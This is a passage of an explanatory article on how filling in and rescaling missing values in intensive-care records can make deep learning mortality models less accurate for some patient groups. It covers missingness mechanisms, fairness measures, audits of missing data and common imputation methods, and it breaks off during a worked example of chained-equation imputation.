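# How imputation and normalisation of missing clinical data can bias deep learning models

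## Missing values in clinical records and what is done with them

Electronic health records contain many missing values because no patient receives every test. Most deep learning models that use these records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital cannot accept missing values. Before training, developers therefore replace each missing value with an estimate (imputation). They also rescale the numbers so that different measurements are comparable (normalisation). Both steps can make the model less accurate for some groups of patients than for others.

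A blood test result appears in a record only if the patient reached a hospital and a clinician thought the test worth ordering. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "clinical presence" for the interaction between patients and the health system that determines what is recorded and when. Access to care, testing guidelines and clinicians' expectations differ between groups of patients, so missingness, meaning the pattern of absent values and the process behind it, often differs too. Developers tend to overlook this. In a literature review that the paper cites, 65% of clinical machine learning papers mentioned missing data, but fewer than 10% stated their assumptions about it and only 24% analysed how their handling of it affected their conclusions.

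Much of the experimental work uses two public collections of intensive care records. The first, MIMIC-III, covers 49,785 admissions of 38,597 adults to one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, with 11.5% dying in hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The second was assembled for the PhysioNet 2012 challenge, a competition in predicting hospital deaths, and contains records of 12,000 adult intensive care stays, with up to 42 variables from the first 48 hours (Silva, Moody and colleagues, 2012, *Predicting Mortality of ICU Patients*). According to *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, the challenge records come from MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III, so a result that holds on both collections has been tested in only one hospital system.

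### From a table with gaps to a prediction

The eight patients below are invented. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, among other causes, so a high value is a warning sign. A dash means nobody measured the patient's lactate.

| Patient | Used for | Heart rate | Lactate (mmol/L) | Mask | Lactate after imputation | Lactate as z-score | Died |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
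| 1 | Training | 118 | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 | +1 | Yes |
| 2 | Training | 82 | – | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | Training | 95 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | Training | 110 | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 | +1 | Yes |
| 5 | Training | 76 | – | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | No |
| 6 | Training | 88 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | −2 | No |
| 7 | Testing | 101 | – | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | Testing | 105 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | −1 | No |

The developer first sets aside patients 7 and 8 as a test set, and no information about them may influence the model before the final evaluation. Real projects usually also hold out some patients for choosing the model's settings. Jeanselme and colleagues studied 67 laboratory tests in 36,296 MIMIC-III patients, using 80% of the patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing.

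The developer then imputes a value for every cell that the mask marks as missing (0) rather than observed (1). The simplest choice is the mean of the observed training values, here (4.0 + 3.0 + 4.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 3.0. If *m* is the mask, *x* the measurement and *x̄* the training mean, the filled-in value is *m·x* + (1 − *m*)·*x̄*. Patient 7 is in the test set but also gets the training mean of 3.0, because a mean that included test patients would leak information about them into the pipeline. Before any of these steps, the developer has to find the missing values, which are not always left blank. The PhysioNet 2012 files code an unknown value as −1, so a careless import would pass a height of −1 cm to the model as a measurement.

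Normalisation most often means converting each value to a z-score, *z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that column in the training data. For the filled-in lactate column, *μ* is 3.0 and *σ* is 1.0, so every imputed value becomes 0. Patients 2, 3, 5 and 7 now have identical lactate inputs, though only patient 3 had the test.

During training, the model adjusts its weights to bring its predicted risks closer to the recorded outcomes. It then predicts a risk between 0 and 1 for each test patient, and the hospital flags those above some threshold. Suppose patient 7's true lactate was 6.0. The model received a z-score of 0 instead of +3, which probably lowers the predicted risk of a patient who died. Patients 2 and 5 had unremarkable heart rates, so their lactate may well have been near 1.0, in which case the same fill is too high for them.

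### Why the values are missing

How wrong an imputed value is depends on why the original is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases by what the probability of a value being missing depends on. Here *x*_obs denotes the values in the record and *x*_mis the true values that were not recorded.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the probability of a gap depends on neither the observed nor the missing values: P(*m* | *x*_obs, *x*_mis) = P(*m*). The training paper *Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* gives the example of a laboratory that loses a day's results because an assay fails. The failure is unrelated to what the results would have been, so the remaining values are a random sample of all the results.

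Data are missing at random (MAR) when the probability of a gap depends only on observed values: P(*m* | *x*_obs, *x*_mis) = P(*m* | *x*_obs). The name is misleading because MAR allows large differences between patients with and without a measurement, provided that the rest of the record explains them. *What is the difference between missing completely at random* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) illustrates this with simulated blood pressures. Among patients without cardiovascular disease, the young have a mean systolic pressure of 110 mmHg and an 80% chance of a missing reading; the elderly have a mean of 120 mmHg and a 20% chance. If the two age groups are equally large, the recorded pressures average 118 mmHg and the missing ones 112 mmHg, so filling every gap with 118 would overstate the average pressure of patients without a reading. But missing and recorded pressures have the same distribution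 within each age group, so a method that takes age into account can estimate the averages correctly.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the probability that a value is missing depends on unobserved values, even after accounting for everything in the record. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index in primary care. Clinicians are more likely to weigh patients and record the result when they see that they are overweight, so patients without a measurement will tend to be lighter than measured patients who match them on every other recorded variable.

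Whether a gap is MAR or MNAR can depend on which other variables the dataset records. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's explanatory dialogue, a researcher objects that men see doctors less often and tend to have higher blood pressure. Missing blood pressure readings would then be MNAR if the dataset omits the patient's sex, and possibly MAR if it includes it. By the same logic, if insurance status affects both a patient's health and the chance of a test, deleting the insurance column can change missing test results from MAR to MNAR.

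Nobody can tell MAR from MNAR from the observed data alone. Suppose clinicians measured lactate in 60 of 100 men in their sixties with the same recorded history, and the average was 3.0. The other 40 might also have averaged 3.0, which fits MAR, or they might have averaged 1.2 because clinicians skipped the test for men who looked well, which is MNAR. The file would contain the same 60 numbers and 40 blanks in either case.

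*Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) recounts a general result that Molenberghs and colleagues proved in 2008. For the same observable data, a MAR model and an MNAR model can give identical probabilities but different predictions for the missing values. An analyst can choose between the models by assuming that the values follow a particular mathematical form, such as a bell curve, but the data cannot confirm that assumption either.

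*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) shows that a strict form of missing at random (MAR), in which the gaps depend only on the complete columns, can be tested against data when at least two columns have gaps. Among patients with the same values in the complete columns, for instance, recorded lactate should have the same distribution whether or not body mass index is missing. A difference would refute this form of MAR, but finding none would not verify it, so the case for MAR has to come from knowledge of how the clinic works.

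### What is different about deep networks

A standard logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, needs complete numeric inputs just as a neural network does. The requirement is harder to meet with networks because they usually take many more inputs. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2018) used a gated recurrent unit, a network that processes a patient's measurements one time step after another. Its standard equations assume a value for every variable at every step, but more than 80% of those values were missing in the paper's versions of MIMIC-III and PhysioNet 2012. A researcher with ten variables can sometimes drop the patients with incomplete records, but doing that with these datasets would leave almost no patients.

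Networks are also sensitive to the scale of their inputs. If a change of units makes every lactate value a thousand times larger, an ordinary regression can shrink the lactate coefficient by the same factor and give identical predictions. A network learns through many small adjustments whose size depends on the size of the inputs, so a column of large numbers can dominate training or make it unstable. Regression with a penalty on large coefficients also depends on scale, but the fitting is usually less fragile. Che and colleagues followed the common practice of rescaling every input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

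The difference that matters most for bias is that a network can learn from the pattern of missing values. In MIMIC-III, Che and colleagues found that how often a variable was missing for a patient correlated with whether the patient died. A developer can supply a mask, which marks the missing values, as extra inputs to either a network or a regression. The regression adds a fixed amount to the score for each missing value unless someone specifies more complicated terms, while a network can learn how combinations of missing values relate to the outcome. In principle, a network can detect missing values without the mask when they have been filled in with the training mean, because few measured values equal that mean to several decimal places.

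This also limits how far some of the fairness evidence applies to deep learning. Jeanselme and colleagues trained only logistic regressions on their imputed data. They showed that imputation can change how a model treats different groups, but the effect could be stronger or weaker in a deep network trained on the same data.

### Measuring performance and comparing groups

The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk would not change it.

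The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, and it depends on the threshold for flagging. Jeanselme and colleagues assumed that a hospital could give priority care to 30% of patients, and counted the patients who later died but whom the model had not flagged for it.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. For PhysioNet 2012, Silva and colleagues checked calibration by sorting patients into ten equal bins by predicted risk and comparing predicted with actual deaths in each bin.

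The subgroup gap is the difference in one of these measures, *d*, between a patient group *g* and all other patients: Δ_g = *d*(*g*) − *d*(not *g*). If a model misses 5 of 20 deaths in the group and 30 of 200 among all other patients, the FNRs are 25% and 15%, and the gap is +10 percentage points. A positive gap means the model performs worse for the group when the measure is FNR, but better when it is AUC.

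Jeanselme and colleagues judge fairness by "equal performance", which means that the fairer of two models is the one with the smaller performance gap between groups. This suits an audit of preprocessing because the auditor can change the imputation, retrain the model and see whether the gap changes. However, a developer can close the gap by making the model worse for the better-served group, so the audit must also report the model's performance for each group.

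The size of the gap between groups also depends on the measure used. AUC within a group compares the group's members only with one another. If missing tests pull a whole group's predicted risks towards the average, the model may still rank its members in the same order while fewer of the sickest reach the hospital's threshold. The groups' FNRs would then differ widely even though their AUCs did not.

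Equal performance is a form of group fairness, the most common family of definitions in health. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) review the alternatives in *What is Fair?*. Statistical parity, also a group definition, requires a model to flag the same share of every group, which rarely makes sense in medicine because disease rates differ. Individual fairness requires similar predictions for similar patients, but there is no agreed way to measure how similar two patients are. Causal fairness requires that a prediction would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group, and checking this takes a causal model that observational data cannot verify. A model generally cannot meet all the criteria at once. For example, when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a model with equal error rates usually cannot also have equal predictive values, so a flagged patient's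 probability of having the outcome would depend on their group.

### Three meanings of bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. If the 40 untested men in the earlier example have a true average lactate of 1.2 and the developer fills in 3.0, the imputed values have a bias of +1.8. Older research on missing data mostly studied this kind of bias in estimates of quantities such as treatment effects.

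People also call a model biased when its predictions err systematically, for instance when it predicts an average risk of 8% for patients of whom 12% die. The usage common in work on fairness is different again and refers to unequal error between groups, which the subgroup gap measures. (The word has looser uses as well. Gao and colleagues list "missing data bias" as a property of any dataset with incompletely measured variables.)

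One kind of bias can occur without another. A network that receives the missingness mask can learn that untested men rarely die, and so predict their risk correctly even when their imputed lactate values are wrong. A model that understates everyone's risk by the same amount is badly calibrated but may show no calibration gap between subgroups. Imputed values that are correct on average in every group can still leave a gap in AUC, because filling in half of one group's lactate values with a single number gives the model less information about that group than about everyone else.

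## Checking what is missing, for whom and why

Before filling gaps, a developer should find out which values are missing, for which patients and, as far as possible, why. This is much harder after imputation, when every cell holds a number whether or not anybody measured it. The developer should therefore build the missingness mask first and keep it. The checks, like the imputation, should use only the training patients' data.

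### How groups come to have different gaps

Jeanselme and colleagues draw three scenarios as causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second. The diagrams contain a patient group *G*, a medical condition *Y*, a measurement *X*₁ that every patient has, a measurement *X*₂ that some patients lack, and the mask entry *O*₂ for *X*₂. In all three, group membership can affect how common the condition is and how it shows up in the two measurements. The diagrams differ in which variable influences *O*₂.

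In the first scenario, limited access to care (S1), a patient's group directly affects which values are missing. For example, a patient whose insurance does not cover annual check-ups has no check-up results. Education, distance to a hospital and mobility can have similar effects. In the pure form of S1, values are missing completely at random within each group, and only the frequency of missing values differs between groups.

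The second scenario (S2) involves guidelines developed on other populations, and the arrow runs from *X*₁ to the mask. Cardiovascular research has concentrated on men, who are more likely to report chest pain when they have heart failure, whereas women may experience fatigue. If chest pain prompts an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), women with heart failure will have fewer scans on record.

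In the third scenario, confirmation bias (S3), the arrow runs from *X*₂ itself to the mask. Clinicians order or record a test when they expect an abnormal result, often because of unrecorded signs, such as the patient looking unwell. For example, general practitioners are more likely to record the weight of underweight and overweight patients.

In S1 and S2, the data are missing at random (MAR), provided that the dataset includes the patient's group and no unrecorded factor also affects testing. In S3, the data are missing not at random (MNAR). This difference affects the choice of imputation method, which the next section covers.

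Groups can have different rates of missing data under S2 and S3 even if clinicians ignore group membership. Suppose clinicians scan 90% of patients with chest pain and 20% of those without, regardless of sex. If 70 of 100 men with heart failure have chest pain but only 40 of 100 women do, 69 men and 48 women get a scan. An auditor who has the chest pain column can find the cause, because men and women with the same symptom are scanned at the same rate.

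For S3, suppose clinicians measure lactate in 80% of patients whose level is high and 30% of those whose level is normal. In a group where 40% of patients have high lactate, 50% are tested; in a group where 20% have high lactate, 40% are tested. The recorded results overstate how common high lactate is, because 64% of them are high in the first group and 40% in the second. The auditor cannot compare patients with the same lactate level, because that would require the missing values.

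Real records probably mix all three scenarios. Clinicians' expectations may also depend on the patient's group, which would add a direct group effect to S3.

### Group differences in intensive care records

Jeanselme and colleagues counted laboratory tests in MIMIC-III during each patient's first day after admission. Their 2022 version gives these averages:

| Patients | Test orders | Distinct tests (of 67) |
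| --- | --- | --- |
| Died by the eighth day | 7.57 | 37.22 |
| Survived | 5.68 | 40.80 |
| Black | 5.24 | 40.94 |
| Other ethnicity | 5.86 | 40.52 |
| Female | 5.54 | 40.75 |
| Male | 6.03 | 40.41 |
| Publicly insured | 5.67 | 40.46 |
| Privately insured | 6.11 | 40.75 |

Patients who died had a third more orders than survivors, as S3 would produce if clinicians monitored the sickest patients more closely. But they had fewer distinct tests, so about 44% of their cells were empty, compared with 39% for survivors. Clinicians may have repeated a narrower set of tests in these patients, though the averages are not enough to confirm this.

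Black patients had 11% fewer test orders than other patients, women 8% fewer than men, and publicly insured patients 7% fewer than privately insured ones. The number of distinct tests hardly differed between these groups, so an audit that counted only empty cells would find almost no disparity. But the prediction model used each patient's most recent result for each test, which tends to be older when fewer tests are ordered.

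These averages do not adjust for how ill the patients were. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, adjusted for illness in 23,426 MIMIC-III patients. They used targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which combines two models. The first predicts the number of measurements from the patient's group, severity scores and other demographic characteristics. The second predicts the group from those scores and characteristics, and its output is used to correct errors in the first. The resulting averages estimate how many measurements each group would have had if the groups had been alike in severity scores and the other demographic characteristics.

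After this adjustment, Black patients averaged 9.65 temperature readings in the first 24 hours, 18% fewer than the 11.70 for White patients. Black patients averaged 32.79 blood pressure readings, White patients 34.22 and Hispanic patients 32.39. Men had about one more temperature reading than women (12.22 against 11.26). Patients aged 65 and over had more temperature readings than those aged 18 to 30 (12.2 against 9.7) but fewer laboratory tests.

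Laboratory testing showed no consistent difference by race, whereas the table above shows fewer orders for Black patients. The adjustment for severity could explain this contrast, and so could the choice of patients. Shi and colleagues included only patients with an arterial line, a catheter that allows continuous monitoring, which excluded 25,606 people. Their results may not hold for less closely monitored patients.

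Two other features of the data make the estimates uncertain. MIMIC-III contains the vital signs that nurses verified, about once an hour, so a low count could reflect busy staff as well as less monitoring. Severity scores depend on measurements, and common scoring rules treat a missing value as normal, so a group with fewer tests can look healthier than it is. This would distort the adjustment for severity.

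*Potential source of bias in AI models*, a 2025 paper on lactate testing in sepsis, points out that taking fewer measurements also makes an abnormal value less likely to appear in the record. Suppose two patients each have a temperature above 39 °C for two hours of the day. Twelve evenly spaced readings would catch the first patient's fever, but six might miss the second's. A model that uses the day's highest temperature as an input would then get a lower value for the second patient, and the mask would mark both values as observed.

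### Testing as a sign of illness

The audit should also measure how strongly missingness is related to the outcome. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 272 common types of laboratory test at two large Boston hospitals. Jeanselme and colleagues cite it as evidence that whether a patient had a test can be more closely related to the outcome than the test's result.

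Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of information for all measurements together by predicting which patients would die in intensive care within the next 12 hours. A model given only the number of measurements and the number of hours without a measurement reached an AUC of 0.76. A model given the actual values and patient characteristics reached 0.85, and one given both sets of data reached 0.86, which was not a significant improvement. Measurement patterns therefore carry a lot of information about the outcome, but in this dataset most of it was also in the values.

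Sparse records can make models less accurate for the groups that have them. In *Mining for Equitable Health* (2023), Emily Getzen, Lyle Ungar and colleagues removed medical events from real patient records to imitate the records of people with poor access to care, and measured how well models predicted disease. Accuracy fell more in groups that tend to get less care.

In such an experiment, deleting events independently would probably make models look more robust to sparse records than they are. It could remove a diabetes diagnosis but leave the insulin prescription, from which a model can infer the diagnosis. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, real records tend to contain both or neither, and the researchers' method accounts for such dependencies.

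### Counting by group and outcome

The audit starts with the observation rate of each variable in each group. For a group of *n* patients, the rate is the sum of the mask *m* over those patients divided by *n*, where *m* is 1 if the variable was recorded and 0 if it was not. For repeated measurements, the auditor should also check the number of readings per patient and the time since the last reading, because the MIMIC-III groups differed in the number of orders but hardly at all in the number of distinct tests.

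Next, the auditor splits each group by outcome. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women die, and clinicians measure lactate in half of the survivors of each sex. They measure it in 80% of the men who die but only 60% of the women who die. The overall observation rates are almost the same, at 53% for men and 51% for women. Yet 4.3% of the untested men die, compared with 8.2% of the untested women. A model trained on both sexes that treated a missing lactate value the same way for each would underestimate the risk for untested women.

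Splitting the data this way soon produces small subgroups. Among the 1,512 Black patients in the study by Shi and colleagues, 25 died in intensive care within five days. If half of those 25 had a given test, the standard error of the observation rate would be 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 30% to 70%. Each rate should therefore appear with its count and confidence interval, and a rate from a handful of patients cannot establish that groups differ.

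### A mistake with the denominator

An observation rate or missing rate for women has to use women's entries as its denominator. This is easy to get wrong. For example, in *Uncovering Algorithmic Fairness in Deep Learning–Based Imputation of Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, Muniz, Lima and colleagues split the PhysioNet 2012 test patients by sex and by age. They report missing rates of 34.51% for women and 45.10% for men, and conclude that men have more missing data in every variable they list.

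The two percentages add up to 79.61%, close to the missing rate of the whole dataset, which Che and colleagues put at more than 80% in their version. Missing rates calculated within each sex would not add up to the overall rate, because the overall rate has to lie between them. The two percentages look like each sex's missing entries as a share of all entries for both sexes.

The counts in the paper can be used to check this. Each patient contributes 48 hours × 37 variables = 1,776 entries, which gives 1,843,488 entries for women, 2,411,808 for men and 4,260,624 in total, including three patients of undefined sex. If the printed percentages were rates within each sex, women and men together would have about 1.724 million missing entries. Reading the age percentages the same way (41.81% for patients aged 65 and over, 37.92% for younger ones) gives only 1.703 million. But the age groups contain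 everyone in the sex groups plus three more patients, so they cannot have fewer missing entries.

The figures no longer conflict if the percentages are shares of all entries. The shares by age add up to 79.73%, which differs from the total by sex by 0.12 points, about what three extra patients would contribute. The rate for women is then the printed share multiplied by all entries and divided by women's entries: 0.3451 × 4,260,624 / 1,843,488 = 79.8%. The same calculation for men gives 79.7%.

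| | Women, as printed | Men, as printed | Women, recomputed | Men, recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All variables | 34.51% | 45.10% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Cholesterol | 43.19% | 56.51% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| pH | 38.38% | 49.18% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| Urine output | 13.35% | 17.36% | 30.9% | 30.7% |

The gap of more than 10 points between the sexes arose almost entirely because the test set had more men. For pH, a measure of blood acidity, the order reverses and women have the higher missing rate. The age comparison reverses too, with 79.6% of entries missing for older patients and 79.9% for younger patients. The error can also hide a difference, as with urine output. The printed figures are nearly equal, at 15.22% for older and 15.58% for younger patients, but the recomputed rates are 29.0% and 32.8%.

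Muniz and colleagues describe the correct calculation in their methods, so the mistake probably happened in the code that produced the table. It does not affect their imputation errors, which a later section discusses. Two quick checks would have caught the mistake. The overall missing rate must lie between the lowest and highest group rates, and the average of the group rates, weighted by group size, must be the same however the patients are divided.

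### Predicting the mask

Observation rates by group do not explain a difference. To investigate further, the auditor can fit a model that predicts the mask. With *p* as the probability that a value is observed, a logistic regression for one variable is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*g* + γ*x*,

where *g* is 1 for patients in the group and 0 for everyone else, and *x* stands for other recorded characteristics. The auditor fits the model first without *x* and then with it. Only columns without gaps, such as age or type of admission, are straightforward to use as *x*, since the others would need imputation themselves.

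In the echocardiogram example, β₁ would be clearly different from zero in the first model and close to zero once *x* included chest pain, as expected under S2. If the group difference remains, the cause could be limited access (S1), S3 or a guideline whose trigger nobody recorded, so the regression can only narrow down the possibilities.

Both the adjusted and unadjusted β₁ are worth reporting. The adjusted β₁ is more informative about the cause, but the unadjusted one describes the difference in the data the prediction model will use, since women with fatigue have fewer scans whatever the reason.

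A more flexible model, such as gradient boosting, can detect missingness that depends on combinations of characteristics, and its AUC on held-out patients indicates how predictable the mask is overall. But AUC is a poor summary of group differences when the group is small. Suppose 10% of patients belong to a minority, and clinicians measured lactate in 60% of them and 80% of everyone else. A model that predicts the mask from group membership alone would have an AUC of only 0.55, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, despite the gap of 20 percentage points. An auditor who tests 67 variables for three group comparisons each at the 5% level should also expect about ten results to appear significant by chance.

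### Little's test

The best-known formal test of missingness is one that the statistician Roderick Little published in 1988. It tests whether data are missing completely at random (MCAR). The test sorts patients by missingness pattern, meaning which columns they have and which they lack, and checks whether the averages of the recorded columns differ between patterns by more than chance would allow. The statistic is

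*d*² = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ (*ȳ*ⱼ − *μ̂*ⱼ)ᵀ *Σ̂*ⱼ⁻¹ (*ȳ*ⱼ − *μ̂*ⱼ).

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of patients with pattern *j*, *ȳ*ⱼ contains the mean of each column recorded for them, and *μ̂*ⱼ and *Σ̂*ⱼ are the means and covariances of those columns estimated from all patients. If the data are MCAR, *d*² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of recorded columns, summed over the patterns, minus the number of columns in the dataset.

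Of the six training patients in the first section's invented table, four have both heart rate and lactate, and two have heart rate only. Because only one column is incomplete, the test reduces to comparing average heart rate between these two patterns. The average is 102.75 beats a minute for the patients with a lactate value and 79 for those without. The test statistic is 3.4 with one degree of freedom, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. At the usual 5% level the test would not reject MCAR, even though the average heart rate is about 24 beats a minute lower in the patients without a lactate value. Six patients are far too few for the test to be reliable, and it will often miss real differences in small samples.

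In a clinical dataset with tens of thousands of patients, by contrast, the test can reject MCAR because of differences too small to matter. With 67 laboratory tests, there may also be almost as many patterns of missing values as patients, which makes the approximation behind the *p*-value doubtful.

The test compares only averages. If general practitioners weigh mainly their thinnest and heaviest patients, the patients with and without a recorded weight might have the same average blood pressure, and the test would miss the pattern. A rejection rules out MCAR, which few people would assume for hospital data anyway, but it doesn't distinguish MAR from MNAR or identify the affected groups. A clear difference in observation rates between two groups is enough to rule out MCAR, and it also shows which groups differ.

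### Patients who disappear with their gaps

Some developers avoid imputation by excluding patients with incomplete records. This changes who is in the dataset, and small differences in missingness between groups can compound across variables. Suppose a model requires ten variables, each recorded for 95% of patients in a majority group and 90% in a minority group. If the gaps are independent, 60% of the majority have all ten values (0.95¹⁰) but only 35% of the minority do (0.90¹⁰). A minority that made up 20% of the original patients would make up 13% of those who remain. Real gaps tend to occur together, which reduces the effect, so the auditor should count the remaining patients in each group.

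Even if the group proportions are unchanged, the remaining patients may be unusual. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, using the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of physical health. Class 1 patients are healthy, and class 4 patients have severe, life-threatening disease. Class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A rule that requires a minimum amount of data will therefore select sicker patients.

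Exclusions often involve administrative fields that nobody thinks of as clinical data. Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, a 2026 study, built models to predict deaths in hospital from COVID-19, using records from more than 70 US institutions. They varied four choices that a reasonable analyst might make either way:

- whether to identify cases by a positive laboratory test or by diagnostic codes
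- how to recognise a hospital stay in the records
- whether the positive test could come up to 7 or up to 10 days before admission
- whether to drop stays without an exact admission time

The four choices produced 16 versions of the dataset. Two more choices, about whether to drop records without a provider or location identifier, raised the number to 64. The versions had statistically significant differences in age, sex, race, ethnicity and survival, although with this many patients even slight differences would be significant.

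Among the first 16 versions, the decision about admission times affected model accuracy most. Analysts need an exact time to select precisely the first 48 hours of measurements, and must estimate that window if they have only a date. Dropping stays without an exact time makes the inputs more precise but excludes patients whose hospitals recorded only the date.

Across the 64 versions, the AUC of a gradient boosting model ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 for all patients and from 0.50 to 0.97 for Asian patients. Haghighathoseini and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals, so some of that wider range is probably noise from small numbers. They also did not test deep learning models.

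In some versions, the training or test data included no Native Hawaiian or multiracial patients, and the study reports an AUC of zero for them. An AUC of zero would normally mean that the model ranked every patient with the outcome below every patient without it. An audit should report such a result as "not estimable" and give the number of patients in the group before and after each exclusion.

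## Choosing a simple or statistical imputation

Once developers know which values are missing and for whom, they decide how to fill the gaps, and most choose a simple method. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) covers 190 machine learning studies, of which 114 reported missing data. Researchers imputed values in 93 studies and excluded patients with incomplete records in 22. They most often filled the gaps in each column with a single statistic calculated from that column, such as its mean. According to Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), most machine learning researchers either do this or delete incomplete rows, and few have studied how the choice affects fairness.

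Every imputation method relies on an assumption about the missing values. If that assumption holds for men but not for women, the imputed values will be less accurate for women, even though the developer applied the same rule to everyone.

### Filling with a normal value

The developer fills every empty cell with a value typical of a healthy person, such as 1.0 mmol/L for lactate. This works well if clinicians skip a test when they expect a normal result, as in the confirmation bias scenario (S3). Jeanselme and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that missing laboratory tests correspond to healthy results.

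Imputing a normal value works badly when access to care is limited (S1), because an untested patient may be very ill. In the first section's invented table, patient 7 had an unmeasured lactate of 6.0 and died. Filling the gaps with 1.0 instead of the training mean of 3.0 would change patient 7's z-score from 0 to about −1, which would wrongly indicate good health to the model.

The reasons for missing tests can also differ within one dataset. Suppose rural patients go untested because the laboratory is far away, and urban patients because they look well. Imputing a normal value would suit the urban patients but make the rural ones look healthier than they are.

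### Filling with the population mean

In mean imputation, the developer averages a variable's recorded training values and fills every gap with the result. The filled-in values are right on average only if the missing values have the same mean as the recorded ones, which is true when data are missing completely at random (MCAR). A common variant uses the median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme results. Jeanselme and colleagues used the median in their 2022 experiments and the mean in a 2023 revision.

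The population mean weights each group by its number of measurements. If a minority makes up 10% of patients, but clinicians test only half of that minority and all other patients, the minority supplies about 5% of the measurements. The mean is then close to the majority's average, so most of the minority's missing values are filled with a number that describes other patients.

A single fill value also leaves the model with less information about groups that have more gaps. But mean imputation may still be better than excluding incomplete records, and Jeanselme and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which it was fairer.

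### Filling with the group mean

Here the developer fills each missing value with the mean of the patient's group. The filled values are right on average if missing and recorded values have the same mean within each group, as in the pure form of S1. The groups can still differ considerably in their means and in how often values are recorded.

Jeanselme (2024) argues against relying on group-specific imputation in *Clinical Presence*, a set of slides on later work from the same project. The slides list the method among current practices when developers care about fairness. It looks like the obvious remedy when the population mean mostly describes the majority.

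Imputing with group-specific means also requires the hospital to know each new patient's group when the model makes a prediction, and someone has to decide what to do for a patient who belongs to several. Splitting the groups further, into Black women, Black men and so on, leaves fewer measurements for calculating each mean. Two untested patients with otherwise identical records would also receive different lactate values, and probably different predicted risks, because of their group alone, which conflicts with individual fairness.

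### Carrying the last observation forward

When a record contains repeated measurements, the developer can fill each gap with the patient's most recent earlier value. This assumes that the value has not changed since. A patient with no earlier value needs a different fill, usually a mean or a normal value.

The error from carrying the last value forward grows with the time between measurements. Suppose a patient's lactate rises steadily by 0.5 mmol/L an hour. If clinicians measure it every two hours, the value carried forward is on average one hour old and 0.5 mmol/L too low. If they measure it every six hours, the value is on average three hours old and 1.5 mmol/L too low. For a steady change of *r* per hour and an interval of *h* hours, the average squared error is *r*²*h*²/3, which is 0.33 for the two-hour interval and 3.0, nine times as much, for the six-hour one.

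Imputed values will therefore be less accurate for a group with fewer repeat tests whenever its members' condition is changing. Patients who are getting worse will appear healthier than they are, and those who are recovering will appear sicker. Clinicians tend to repeat a test when they notice a change, which limits the error, but not for patients whose deterioration they miss.

Researchers can build the same assumption into a model without calling it imputation. Jeanselme and colleagues used each patient's most recent laboratory result from the first day in intensive care, so a 20-hour-old result counted the same as one from the last hour.

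Linear interpolation between two readings often gives smaller errors than carrying the earlier one forward. But it uses the later reading, so it is legitimate only when both readings come before the prediction. For example, a model that updates a patient's risk every hour cannot use the next hour's result.

### Multiple imputation by chained equations

Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) estimates each missing value from the patient's other values. It produces several completed datasets, because a single one would hide how uncertain the estimates are. The procedure has five steps:

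1. Fill every gap with a placeholder, such as the column's median.
2. Choose one incomplete column and fit a regression that predicts it from all the other columns, using only patients with a recorded value in that column.
3. For each patient without a recorded value, replace the placeholder with a random draw from the distribution that the regression predicts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other incomplete columns, using the newest imputed values as inputs. One pass through all the columns is an iteration.
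5. After several iterations, save the completed dataset, then start again with new random draws to produce the next one.

In their 2022 experiments, Jeanselme and colleagues used 10 iterations and produced 10 datasets, then trained a separate prediction model on each. For each test patient, they used the imputation models fitted on the training data to generate 10 versions of the record, then averaged the predictions of the 10 prediction models.

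The first section's invented table shows what the regression adds. Four training patients have both a heart rate and a lactate value, and the best-fitting line through them is

lactate = 3.0 + 0.092 × (heart rate − 102.75).

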